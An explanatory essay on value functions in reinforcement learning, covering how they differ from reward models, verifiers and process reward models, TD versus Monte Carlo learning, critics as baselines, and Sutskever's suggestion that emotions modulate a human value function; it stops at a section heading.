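# Value functions as inner evaluators, and whether they could make learning from experience fast and robust

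## What a value function is and what it is not

A value function predicts how much reward a learner will collect from its present situation onward. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from scores on its own attempts instead of copying correct examples. These scores often come late. A chess game has no score until it ends, and a proof has none until someone has read it. A value function is the usual way for a learner to tell sooner that it is doing badly, because the prediction can drop long before the score arrives.

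Value functions have lately drawn attention outside reinforcement learning. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*, November 2025) that emotions may modulate a value function in people. Testing that suggestion requires a fairly strict definition of the term, since researchers use at least half a dozen other scores that closely resemble value functions.

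### The basic quantities

The learner that acts is the agent: an animal, a robot or a language model. At each moment it is in some state, s, and takes an action, a. Its policy, π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. After an action the agent may receive a reward, r, a single number that comes from the environment, a grader or the body. The point of learning is to get more of it over a whole attempt, so the quantity that matters is the return, the total reward from a given moment t to the end:

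Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives a hundred actions from now counts as about 0.37, and with γ = 1 it counts in full.

Nobody knows the return in advance, but one can ask what it would be on average. That average is the state value:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

The E stands for an average over everything that might happen next if the agent goes on following its policy. In plain words, V(s) is what this agent usually gets from here. The action value fixes the next action and leaves everything after it to the policy:

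Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

The advantage is the difference between the two, and it measures how much better or worse the action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose a language model is partway through a maths problem. It will earn a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, with no reward for intermediate steps and no discounting. The value of a state is the average reward the model would go on to earn from it, which here equals its chance of reaching the right answer. Say that chance is 0.6. The model then drops a minus sign, and from the resulting line it reaches the right answer only one time in five. So V(s) = 0.6, Q(s, a) = 0.2, and the slip has an advantage of −0.4. The reward for that step is zero, as it would have been for a good step, but the predicted chance of success has fallen from 0.6 to 0.2.

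The value of 0.6 before the step depends on the model as much as on the problem. Suppose the model drops the sign one time in five and then succeeds with probability 0.2, and otherwise writes a sound line and succeeds with probability 0.7. The value before the step is then 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.6. The sound line has an advantage of only +0.1, because the model writes it most of the time anyway. If further training teaches the model to catch its sign errors, so that it recovers from the bad line half the time, the value of that line rises from 0.2 to 0.5, although its text is the same. The value before the step rises to 0.66, and the advantage of the bad line goes from −0.4 to −0.16.

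Sutskever used chess as an example. A player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, without having to finish the game. The rules reward only the result, not captures, so the loss lowers the value of the position and not the reward. Losing a piece doesn't always lower the value, since a player who gives up a queen to force checkmate has fewer pieces but a nearly certain win. Counting pieces is therefore a rough stand-in for a value function, and a good player's sense of the position is a better one.

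### Language models as agents

Developers pre-train a large language model on an enormous body of writing, adjusting it to give a high probability to the token (a word or a fragment of one) that actually comes next. They then usually fine-tune it on instructions paired with good responses. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and training raises the probability of those that score well. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this last stage fits the scheme above. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. The next state is the old text with one more token on the end, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens. The reward is typically zero until the response is complete. *Reinforcement Learning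 from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that developers also tend to set γ to 1 because they are optimising the whole response and not its separate tokens.

At the bare prompt, the value is the average score the model would get over many attempts at the task. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) describes it as then tracking how the expected score changes as the model writes. With text, unlike in most environments, one can go back to an unfinished response and let the model try again from the same place. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) did this with partial solutions to maths problems. It computed a reference value for a given point by sampling 256 continuations and taking the share that ended in the right answer, with a standard error of about 0.03 at worst. A learned value function is a network that estimates the same number without the repeated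 sampling.

Because a step of text leads to exactly one next state, and no reward arrives before the end, the advantage of a step is the chance of success after it minus the chance before it. Kazemnejad and colleagues plotted these differences for solutions to competition problems and found that most steps changed the chance of success little or not at all. In a solution they print as an illustration, one step is decisive, and the model always finishes correctly after writing it.

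### Scores that resemble a value function

Training systems that use value functions also use several other scores, often with similar names and sometimes with the same network design. They differ in what they estimate and in whether the correct score changes when the agent gets better or worse.

| Score | What it records or estimates | Does it depend on the agent's current policy? |
|---|---|---|
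| Reward | The score that an action or attempt has earned | No |
| Reward model trained on preferences | How people would rate a finished response against other responses | No |
| Verifier | Whether a finished answer passes a check | No |
| Process reward model | Whether a single step is correct | No, if its labels concern correctness |
| Language model as judge | Whatever the prompt asks for | Only if the prompt asks about this agent's chances |
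| Stated confidence | How sure the agent reports being, usually about an answer it has given | It shifts with training, but need not follow the true chance |
| Value function | The return this agent will collect from here | Yes |

Developers use a reward model when no rule can grade the answer, as with the tone of a letter. Annotators pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and developers train the model to score the preferred one higher. In the standard version that Lambert describes, the probability that people prefer the first response to the second is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are their scores and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If r₁ is higher than r₂ by 1, that probability is about 73 per cent. Adding 10 to every score would not change the training objective, which depends only on the gap between scores, so a score of 3 on its own does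 not represent any amount of future success. The model also scores the finished text, and gives the same text the same score whichever agent wrote it.

Strictly, a verifier checks an answer without predicting anything, for example by comparing the final answer with a known one or running a program's tests. Confusingly, researchers also use the word for trained networks that estimate whether an answer will turn out correct. Lambert classes these as outcome reward models. They are the closest of all to value functions, since they can give a probability of final correctness after every token, but they differ in their training data. An outcome reward model learns from a fixed collection of attempts labeled with their results, while a value function's targets normally come from fresh attempts by the current policy and change as the policy changes. If the fixed collection came from a weaker model,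 a prediction of 0.2 estimates that model's chance of success, which may differ from the current policy's.

Robotics also has a near-duplicate of the value function, a model that predicts the probability of success. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares such a model with a critic, which is a value function that developers train alongside a policy and use to improve it. The two have the same target when the only reward comes at the end and the discount factor γ is 1. But the success model supplies the reward, and developers can keep it frozen while the robot's policy changes.

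Process reward models are the hardest to distinguish from value functions. Originally, the term meant a model that scores each step of a solution as correct, neutral or incorrect. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) stress in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that a process reward model assesses the current step, whereas a value model estimates the prospect of reaching the right answer later. But human labels for every step are expensive, so many developers generate them automatically by having a language model complete the solution several times from each step. In one version that Zhang and colleagues tried, a step counts as correct if any of eight completions reaches the right answer, which makes the label a crude estimate of value rather than a judgement of the step. This method would label the dropped minus sign above, which has a 0.2 chance of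 recovery, "correct" about 83 per cent of the time.

Their results show the difference. They trained process reward models on three kinds of labels and tested how well each model found the first wrong step in a solution, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Human labels gave 56.5, labels from a language model judge gave 46.5, and labels from sampled completions gave 40.1, even though the human set was less than a third the size of the other two. When the task was to pick the best of eight finished answers, the order reversed, with average accuracies of 64.9 for human labels, 65.3 for judge labels and 65.9 for completion labels. These gaps are small, and a majority vote among the eight answers beat all three at 66.2. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the completion labels had taught the model more about how solutions end up than about where they go wrong.

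Other researchers have deliberately dropped the correctness meaning. *AgentPRM* (2025) defines a process reward model for agents that predicts the action value Q, and keeps the old name. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that the score for a step should instead be an advantage. In their example, a search program compares a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 with a step from a different partial solution that raises it by 0.20. If the harmful step started from 0.60 and the helpful one from 0.30, say, their action values are 0.55 and 0.50, and a search that ranks by Q keeps the harmful step because of the progress made before it. Readers can therefore learn very little from the label "process reward model" and have to look at how the developers made the training targets.

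A language model used as a judge can fill any of these roles. Lambert reproduces a typical prompt, which instructs the judge to pick the better of two answers to a user's question. Used this way, the judge substitutes for human preferences. Zhang and colleagues had a judge mark individual steps, which makes it a process reward model. Patel suggested to Sutskever that a judge could be called a value function. That would be accurate if the judge were prompted to estimate how likely a particular agent was to finish from its unfinished attempt, and if it had enough information about that agent to do so. A strong judge that rated the attempt by its own ability to finish would be estimating the value of its own policy instead of the agent's.

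Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model gives when asked how sure it is. In a typical example, the prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model an answer it has already given and asks how likely that answer is to be correct, on a ten-grade scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This kind of rating applies to a finished answer. An agent partway through a long task can be rightly confident about its next command and still be heading for failure.

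Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, asked a small open model for the probability that the whole attempt would succeed given everything so far, which for a pass-or-fail task is the value by definition. Across three simulated environments, the chance that a step from a successful attempt got a higher estimate than a step from a failed one was between 0.46 and 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing. Training the model's estimates against real outcomes raised this to between 0.68 and 0.85. Part of that gain came from tracking how far along the attempt was, since a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output did as well or better in two of the three environments. After Hathidara removed that influence, the trained model still scored between 0.63 and 0.81, while the untrained one fell to about chance.

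Larger models can also misjudge their chance of success. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models software repair tasks and, after every tool call, asked them to estimate their chance of eventual success. Most of the models did not give better estimates as they learned more about each task, although the researchers had expected them to, and every Claude Sonnet model tested became more overconfident. Newer models have since replaced these ten, so the numbers may be out of date. Even so, a model's reported probability of success can be a wrong estimate of its own value.

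### A correct step on a path the agent cannot finish

Suppose the model in the maths example rewrites a hard integral with a valid substitution, but it is poor at the kind of integral that results and reaches the right answer from there one time in twenty. A process reward model in the original sense should give the step full marks, and so should a judge that checks the algebra. A verifier has no final answer to check yet. The value is 0.05. The full marks and the low value are both right, because the step is correct and the agent will probably fail. If the step were labelled from eight sampled completions, all eight would fail with probability 0.95⁸, or about 0.66, and the correct step would then go into the training data as an error.

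Setlur and colleagues use a case of this kind to ask which policy's values should be used to judge a step. Their weak policy writes both a correct step and an incorrect one, and rarely solves the problem from either, so its own values barely distinguish the two. A very strong policy's values don't distinguish them either, because it can solve the problem from both. The steps' values differ more under a policy that can solve it from the correct step but not the incorrect one. The researchers propose using the change in that policy's chance of success as an extra reward for the agent in training. They also defend steps that a correctness score would penalise, arguing that a model may need to write something trivial, repetitive or even wrong before it finds the answer.

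Because the substitution has a low value, the agent should probably look for another route when choosing what to do next. That low value is a poor guide to what to practise, because an agent that followed its present values would avoid the substitution and so get little practice at the integral that follows, which is the part it needs to learn.

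## How a value function is learned and why it can speed up learning

An agent has to estimate the values of states from the states it has passed through and the rewards it has received. There are two basic ways to do this. Monte Carlo methods update the estimates after an attempt is over, using the return that followed each state. Temporal-difference (TD) methods adjust each state's estimate towards the next state's estimate while the attempt is still under way. The two methods can produce different estimates from the same experience, and sometimes one needs far less experience than the other.

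### Waiting for the outcome or updating along the way

A Monte Carlo learner starts with a guess V(s) for every state. When an attempt ends, it works out the return Gₜ that followed each state it visited, and moves its estimate for that state part of the way towards the return:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α(Gₜ − V(sₜ))

The step size α (alpha) is a number from 0 to 1. With α = 1/n at the nth visit, the estimate is the average of the returns so far. A fixed α gives recent returns more weight, which is useful if the policy keeps changing.

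A TD learner doesn't wait for Gₜ. One step later it has received a reward and reached a new state, for which it already has an estimate, and it uses those two in place of the return:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α(rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ))

The TD error, δₜ (delta), is the quantity that α multiplies. If no reward arrives and the discount factor γ is 1, it equals the change in the prediction. Researchers call this kind of update bootstrapping because the learner uses one estimate to correct another.

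*Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, illustrates the difference with a commuter who keeps predicting how long the drive home will take. The "reward" is the number of minutes that pass, so the value of a point on the route is the expected time left. On leaving the highway, the commuter expects 15 more minutes. Ten minutes later, the commuter is stuck behind a slow truck and expects 10 more. The rest of the drive takes 13, so the drive from the highway exit took 23 minutes.

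The Monte Carlo error for the exit is 23 − 15 = 8 minutes, and the commuter can work it out only after getting home. The TD error is 10 + 10 − 15 = 5 minutes, and it is available as soon as the commuter is behind the truck and makes the new prediction. The missing 3 minutes turn up later, as the error in the prediction made behind the truck. This holds generally. If the estimates don't change during an attempt, the Monte Carlo error is the discounted sum of the TD errors that follow:

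Gₜ − V(sₜ) = δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ + γ²δₜ₊₂ + …

The total prediction error is therefore the same for both methods, but TD learning assigns each part of it to the stretch of road where it arose.

Sutton (1988) traces temporal difference (TD) learning to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which compared its evaluations of successive positions and used the difference to correct the earlier one. Neuroscientists have since found dopamine signals that resemble TD errors, and Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, report a circuit in mice that seems to compute them.

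### Two answers from the same eight attempts

Sutton and Barto's example "You are the Predictor" shows the two methods giving different estimates. A process has two states, A and B, and an observer sees eight attempts. One starts in A, moves to B without a reward, and ends there with a reward of 0. The other seven start in B, and six end with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0. The observer has to estimate the values of A and B from these attempts.

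Monte Carlo and TD learning both give V(B) = 0.75, because the process visited B eight times and a reward of 1 followed six of those visits. For A, Monte Carlo has only one return to average, which was 0, so V(A) = 0. TD learning estimates A's value from the reward on the move to B plus the value of B. That reward was 0 and B is worth 0.75, so if the learner goes over the eight attempts repeatedly until its estimates settle, V(A) = 0.75.

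The Monte Carlo answer is the pair of values with the smallest squared error on the returns observed in these eight attempts. The TD answer is the pair that would be correct if the process matched the model that makes the data most probable. In that model, A always leads to B and B gives a reward three times in four, so the value of A is 0.75.

The better answer depends on whether the route to B affects what happens afterwards. If it doesn't (the Markov property), 0.75 is the better forecast, and the one failure after A is weak evidence against it, because a quarter of all visits to B end that way. But if A is leaving home without a passport and B is the queue at the border, 0 is the better forecast, because the label B leaves out whether the traveller has a passport.

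More data of the same kind would not correct the TD estimate. If twenty attempts went through A and all failed, while six of the seven that started in B still succeeded, both methods would put B at 6/27, or about 0.22. TD would also put A at 0.22, although nobody who starts there ever succeeds, while Monte Carlo would keep A at 0. A finer description of the state that separates travellers with passports from those without would fix this, but it has its own drawback.

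### How a critic trains a policy

So far the policy has stayed fixed. To improve it, developers of language models mostly use some version of the policy gradient. A policy network has a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters, and the gradient is the direction in which changing them raises the expected return fastest. One can estimate it from sampled attempts:

g = E[Σₜ Ψₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

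The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which changing the parameters makes the action aₜ more likely in the state sₜ. The weight Ψₜ (psi) sets how strongly training pushes in that direction, or away from it if the weight is negative. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) lists six weights that give the same gradient on average, including the total reward of the attempt, the advantage of the action, and the TD error under a perfectly accurate value function. Some of the six give much noisier estimates than others.

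With the total reward as the weight and a pass-or-fail score, every success makes all of its actions more likely, including the bad ones, and every failure changes nothing. A critic helps here by supplying a baseline, a number b(s) that the learner subtracts from the return. The subtraction leaves the average gradient as it was, because the probabilities of all the actions in a state always add up to 1:

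E[b(s) ∇ log π(a | s)] = b(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = b(s) ∇ 1 = 0

The baseline b(s) only has to be independent of the action the agent is about to take, so it need not be accurate. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that a poorly trained critic used as a baseline makes the gradient noisier but does not bias it.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward can greatly reduce the noise. Suppose an agent chooses with equal probability between two ways to continue a solution, one of which succeeds 95 per cent of the time and the other 85 per cent. The value of the state is 0.9. If the weight is the reward alone, then nine times out of ten training makes the chosen continuation more likely, whichever it was. With a baseline of 0.9, a success has a weight of +0.1 and a failure −0.9, and the variance of the gradient estimate falls about tenfold. On a hard task, with success rates of 15 and 5 per cent and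 a value of 0.1, subtracting the value removes only about a tenth of the variance. Baselines therefore help most on tasks that the agent can usually do already.

Even a perfect baseline doesn't remove the effect of luck after the action. In the maths problem from the previous section, the model has a 0.6 chance of success, then drops a minus sign, which lowers the chance to 0.2. Suppose that in one attempt it recovers and gets the right answer. The return minus the baseline is 1 − 0.6 = +0.4, so training on that attempt makes the slip more likely. Over many attempts the error averages out, because four out of five attempts with the slip fail and score −0.6, which brings the average to −0.4. If the critic's estimates are correct, the TD error for the slip is −0.4 however the attempt ends.

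Schulman and colleagues combine the two in generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which adds up the TD errors from the action onward and gives later ones less weight:

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The setting λ (lambda) runs from 0 to 1. At λ = 0 the sum includes only the immediate TD error, and at λ = 1 it equals the actual return minus the baseline. In the attempt above, the TD errors are −0.4, +0.3 and +0.5. With γ = 1, the slip's score is therefore −0.4 at λ = 0, about −0.13 at λ = 0.5, about +0.34 at λ = 0.95 and +0.4 at λ = 1.

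Setting λ to 0 is always best only if the critic is right. Suppose the critic misses the dropped sign and puts the chance of success after it at 0.7. At λ = 0, the dropped sign scores +0.1 in every attempt, so training with this critic keeps reinforcing it however many attempts the agent makes. At λ = 1, the wrong estimate cancels out of the dropped sign's score. A low λ therefore reduces variance but adds bias. Schulman and colleagues regard bias as more harmful, since more samples reduce variance, while a biased method can settle on a poor policy even with unlimited data. Using intermediate values of λ, they trained simulated two-legged robots to run with the equivalent of one to two weeks of experience.

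The same λ has different effects in short and long attempts. If the only reward comes at the end and λ is 0.95, the real outcome has a weight of about 0.6 per cent in the score of an action a hundred steps from the end. Nearly all the rest comes from the critic's predictions. Discounting has a similar effect on long tasks. With a γ of 0.99, the learner largely ignores consequences more than about a hundred steps away, even with a perfect critic.

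Besides their role in training, value functions can also help an agent choose actions. AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's programs for Go and other board games, search possible lines of play and use a value network to evaluate the resulting positions, so they don't have to play each line out to the end.

### Why a single final score gives a noisy gradient

The argument that critics make learning faster starts from what happens without one. In outcome-only training, every action in an attempt gets its credit from one score at the end. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, set out a standard bound on how noisy the gradient can then be. Let H be the horizon, the number of actions in the attempt, let r be the final score, and let Xₜ stand for ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ). One attempt gives the estimate

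ĝ = r · Σₜ Xₜ

with the sum running over all H actions. The bound needs two main assumptions. The score must lie between 0 and 1 however long the attempt is, and the average squared size of Xₜ must never exceed some constant C that doesn't depend on H.

Given everything that came before step t, the average of Xₜ is zero, for the same reason that a baseline drops out of the gradient. The pushes at different steps are therefore uncorrelated, and in the squared size of their sum all the cross terms average to zero:

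E‖Σₜ Xₜ‖² = Σₜ E‖Xₜ‖² ≤ CH

Since r² is at most 1, multiplying by the score can't make this larger, and so

Var(ĝ) ≤ E[r² ‖Σₜ Xₜ‖²] ≤ CH

Averaging over B independent attempts divides the bound by B. If attempts become a hundred times longer, an agent may therefore need a hundred times as many of them per update to keep the same guarantee. When rewards arrive at every step and add up, the return itself can grow in proportion to H, and the bound then grows faster, with H³.

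This is an upper bound, so the real noise could grow more slowly. Learning also depends on the size of the noise relative to the true gradient, and if the true gradient shrinks as tasks get longer, the bound on this relative noise grows faster than H. Wei and colleagues measured the relative noise in two simulated control tasks. They used policies trained with a critic but estimated the gradient without one, taking the average score of several attempts from the same start as the baseline. When they raised the horizon from 5 actions to 200, the relative noise rose from 13 to 533 for a pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 for a running robot. The noise in these tasks therefore grew roughly in proportion to the horizon, by about 41 and 28 times for attempts 40 times as long.

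### How much information a pass or fail carries

The other common argument counts bits. If an agent succeeds with probability p, learning whether it passed or failed gives, on average,

I(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5. At p = 0.01 it is only about 0.08 bits. A success at such a task would be worth 6.6 bits, but it happens once in a hundred attempts, and each of the failures is worth about 0.014 bits because everyone expected it.

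Pre-training looks far more informative by this measure. Toby Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, calculates that each token of text can provide up to about 16 bits, enough to pick one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. Knowing how common each token is lowers this to about 11 bits, and a model learns even less from a token it already considered fairly likely. Ten thousand tokens of text can provide at most 160,000 bits, compared with at most 1 bit from an attempt of the same length that ends in a pass or fail. Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar argument and stresses that the model must already succeed fairly often before reinforcement learning can teach it much.

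*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, notes that reinforcement learning on language models works much better than this count suggests. Large gains often come within a few hundred or a few thousand updates, and sometimes within ten. The essay also notes that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts works less well than the policy gradient, even though fine-tuning gives a training signal at every token and the policy gradient uses only one score per attempt. If bits per token were all that mattered, fine-tuning should work better.

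The proposed explanation is that most of the bits in next-token prediction are irrelevant to the task, such as those that determine which of several equivalent phrasings comes next. The final score carries very little information, but all of it concerns success. If the model is already close to the behaviour that developers want, a few such bits may be enough. According to the essay, the rest of the argument still holds. Reinforcement learning could not teach a model language from scratch, and developers increasingly prepare models for it with extra training on examples that resemble the later tasks.

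This seems a good answer to the claim that outcome-only training can hardly work, but it answers the argument about noise less well. Even if a bit of feedback is entirely about success, it doesn't show which of ten thousand tokens produced the outcome, and the essay acknowledges in a footnote that the signal may have high variance.

The essay also gives a reason to be wary of critics. An agent learning from nothing has so little information that variance is its main problem, and it can tolerate some bias. A language model after pre-training has finely tuned parameters, and an update in almost any wrong direction damages it. The essay uses this difference to explain why value functions worked well for game-playing agents and poorly for language models. The claim about language models is too sweeping, since Wei and colleagues found that training with a critic usually did better when each update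 used few attempts. But bias may well be more harmful to a model that is already trained.

### Reusing old outcomes

A critic lets the learner learn more from each outcome. A typical policy-gradient method without a critic uses each attempt for one or two updates and then discards it. If there is a critic, the outcome also updates its parameters, which store something like a running average of the outcomes that follow each kind of state. Suppose fifty earlier attempts contained a dropped minus sign and ten of them still succeeded. The critic can then score the next line with that error at about 0.2 before the attempt has finished, so the agent can judge the step from fifty outcomes instead of one.

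The amount of data this saves is known precisely in simple cases. Sutton argued in 1988 that TD methods use experience more efficiently than methods that wait for outcomes, and experiments mostly supported this, but for a long time nobody could show how large the gain was or when to expect it. Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, worked this out for processes with a finite number of states, a fixed policy and a separate estimate for each state. The gain depends on how often attempts that start differently reach the same states.

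In their example, a shop tests 100 versions of a web page. Some visitors click through to a checkout page, which is the same for everyone, and some of those buy. Monte Carlo estimates the value of each version as the share of its own visitors who buy something. TD estimates the value of the checkout page from everyone who reaches it, then multiplies this by each version's click rate.

Suppose the shop shows each version to 1,000 visitors, 5 per cent of them click, and 10 per cent of those who click buy. Each version has about five sales, so a Monte Carlo estimate is typically off by about 45 per cent of the true rate. TD estimates the purchase rate from about 5,000 visits to the checkout and only the click rate from each version's own visitors, so it is typically off by about 14 per cent.

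Cheikhi and Russo's first theorem gives the ratio of the two squared errors when there are many attempts. For each state an attempt might reach, take the fraction of all visits to it that came by way of the starting state. The ratio is a weighted average of these fractions, with more weight on states that the attempt is likely to reach and where much of the uncertainty about the result is settled. In the shop, about 90 per cent of the variance arises at the checkout, where only one visit in a hundred comes from any given page. The other 10 per cent arises on the page itself, where the fraction is 1 because there are no visits from other pages to share. The ratio is therefore about 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1, or roughly 0.1, which matches the errors above.

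The gain can be even greater when the learner estimates how much better one option is than another, which is what a policy depends on. If two paths lead to the same state, TD uses the same estimate of that state's value for both, so any error in that estimate cancels when the learner subtracts one path's value from the other's. Only error from the steps before the paths meet remains. Cheikhi and Russo prove that the squared error of a TD comparison is bounded by a multiple of the time the paths take to meet, whereas the Monte Carlo error grows with the full length of the attempts.

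They checked this in a simulation with five possible states at each step and 2,000 attempts. At a horizon of 120 steps, the squared error of TD's value estimates was about five times smaller than Monte Carlo's, and up to 100 times smaller for the difference in value between two starting states. Monte Carlo's error for that difference grew linearly with the horizon, while TD's stayed flat. In other simulations, TD's advantage shrank as the paths met later, and the two methods produced identical estimates when the paths met only at the very end.

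The shop example can have the same problem as the passport example. If purchases at the checkout depend on which page the visitor saw, the TD estimates are biased. Recording the page as part of the state fixes this, but then no two versions lead to the same state, and TD loses its advantage. In general, including more of the past in the state lowers the risk of bias but reduces how much experience TD can share between different histories.

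Language models fare badly in this trade-off. Their state is the prompt plus everything they have written, so two responses that differ in one early word never reach the same state again, even if they then do the same algebra. In the exact setting of the theorem, TD would therefore have no advantage over Monte Carlo. A critic network can still share experience between similar texts by giving them similar values, but it can do this just as well when trained on final outcomes. The proven savings apply more naturally to a robot or an animal, which can reach the same place by many routes.

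### What a critic trained on outcomes cannot add

A critic that learns only from final scores has no information about reward beyond what those scores contain. A thousand attempts at a task with a success rate of 0.01 give at most about 81 bits on what leads to success. Any further information has to come from another source. Developers often build the critic from a pre-trained language model, which was trained on a great deal of good and bad algebra, or give it material that they hide from the policy, such as a reference answer.

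The critic also needs training on attempts of its own before it is reasonably accurate and therefore useful. When Wei and colleagues trained an agent to work in a computer terminal, they first gave its critic 250 updates on 64 attempts each, or 16,000 attempts in all. One-step bootstrapping can make the start even slower. If all the estimates begin at zero, the first success raises only the value of the last state before the reward. A later attempt has to pass through that state to raise the value of the state before it. Wei and colleagues and Venkatraman and colleagues avoid this by training their critics on the full return, which corrects the estimates for every state in the attempt at once.

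No choice of target helps if there are no successes to learn from. At a success rate of one in a thousand, an agent that makes 200 attempts has an 82 per cent chance of failing them all. If it does, a critic trained on those attempts will learn that every state is worth 0. Its TD errors will then all be 0, so the policy will get no guidance about where to look.

Once some attempts succeed, the remaining problem is the critic's errors. The expected squared error of a gradient averaged over B attempts is the squared bias plus the variance divided by B, so a larger batch reduces only the variance term. Bootstrapping from an imperfect critic lowers the variance but adds bias, and the errors can grow if the agent seeks out actions that the critic overrates. A critic is therefore most attractive when each update uses few attempts, though not necessarily early in training, when it has seen few attempts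 in total and its estimates are at their worst. On this reasoning, the best case for a critic is a long training run with long, resource-intensive attempts, where each update uses a small batch but the critic learns from many outcomes overall.

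## The claim that people learn fast because they carry an inner evaluator

An inner evaluator that started from nothing at a teenager's first driving lesson would have seen too few outcomes by the tenth hour to predict well. So if an inner evaluator explains why people learn to drive quickly, most of it must exist before the first lesson. Sutskever thinks it does, and that evolution supplied part of it.

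### Sutskever's argument

He gave the argument in pieces, in answer to different questions from Patel. Put in order, its premises are:

1. Under outcome-only training, an agent learns nothing from an attempt until the attempt ends.
2. A value function can judge the attempt earlier. If a model concludes after a thousand steps that a line of proof is going nowhere, it can immediately mark down the decision that started it.
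3. People have a value function, and theirs is extremely robust, with a few exceptions such as addiction. It gives a teenage driver an immediate sense of how badly things are going, without an external teacher.
4. Emotions modulate this function in some important way that evolution hard-coded.
5. Emotions are fairly simple, and simple signals are useful in a very broad range of situations. Feelings that evolved mostly in our mammal ancestors therefore still serve people well in a very different world.

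If all five are true, people can learn quickly and reliably from experience that nobody grades.

The first two premises hold up, but Sutskever's support for the claims about people is much weaker. For emotion he relies on a man who lost his feelings through brain damage and could then hardly make a decision. For robustness he relies mainly on the teenage driver, but a learner usually has an external teacher in the next seat, either an instructor or a parent. Ten hours of practice (a figure he credits to the AI researcher Yann LeCun) also produces only a beginner, and new drivers crash far more often than experienced ones.

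He expects value functions to make reinforcement learning more efficient, but he also thinks that anything one can do with a value function can be done without one, only more slowly. He considers it a more fundamental problem that models generalize dramatically worse than people, a gap he called obvious without offering a measurement.

A learner without an inner evaluator can still learn, only more slowly, if it can make unlimited harmless attempts, because enough attempts will average out the noise. But a teenager learning to drive can't crash a thousand cars, and an animal has to find food within days, so a learner with a short life may never learn this way.

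When Patel asked how to give models the human ability to learn this way, Sutskever said he had many opinions but that circumstances made them hard to discuss. He has therefore described publicly what he thinks is missing, but not how he would supply it. He takes the existence of people as proof that it is possible, though he said that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which could be an obstacle.

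### Three readings of "emotion is a value function"

Patel asked what emotions correspond to in machine learning. Sutskever replied, "Some kind of a value function thing", but added that he didn't think there was a great analogy. Later he described emotions as making people tire of one reward and pursue another, which sounds more like a change in the reward. Patel was similarly unsure whether to call the drives that come from the brainstem a value function or a reward function. "Value function" could mean at least three things here, with different consequences for learning.

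An emotion could be an inborn reward. The jolt of fear at a lorry's horn would then be a bad score in itself, and the driver would learn to avoid whatever led to it. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) compare the reward in reinforcement learning to what psychologists call primary reward, which affects an animal through processes that evolution wired in. They add that all of an animal's reward signals come from inside the animal. Even the reward signal for food comes from neurons that respond to it.

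An emotion could instead be a value learned from inborn rewards. A driver who drifts towards the kerb feels uneasy because doing so on a bicycle years ago ended in a fall. The unease is a prediction, and it can act as a reward signal for learning what to do earlier.

Or it could be an inborn starting guess. A child might start with a low value estimate for any situation where something large is approaching fast, and then correct it with experience.

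Only the learned prediction is strictly a value function. A value depends on the agent's policy, so the value of a skid has to rise as the driver gets better at recovering from one. A starting guess can change in this way, unlike a signal that evolution fixed for life, but the more it changes, the less of it comes from evolution. Taken literally, a hard-coded value function is therefore either a reward or a first guess. Sutskever's word "modulate" is loose enough to allow a mixture, in which fixed signals keep adjusting a mostly learned function.

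A learned value should fade when the reward it predicts stops arriving, and a starting guess should give way to evidence, but an inborn reward should persist. Singh and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to classify curiosity. Under some conditions, hungry rats would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat, and they will cross electrified grids to reach one. Monkeys press a bar for the chance to look out of a window. The chance to explore stays attractive without any further pairing with food, whereas a learned reinforcer normally loses its power. Children also explore so soon after birth that they have had little opportunity to learn that exploring leads to other rewards. Curiosity, at least, therefore looks like an inborn reward.

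### A bonus that leaves the best policy alone

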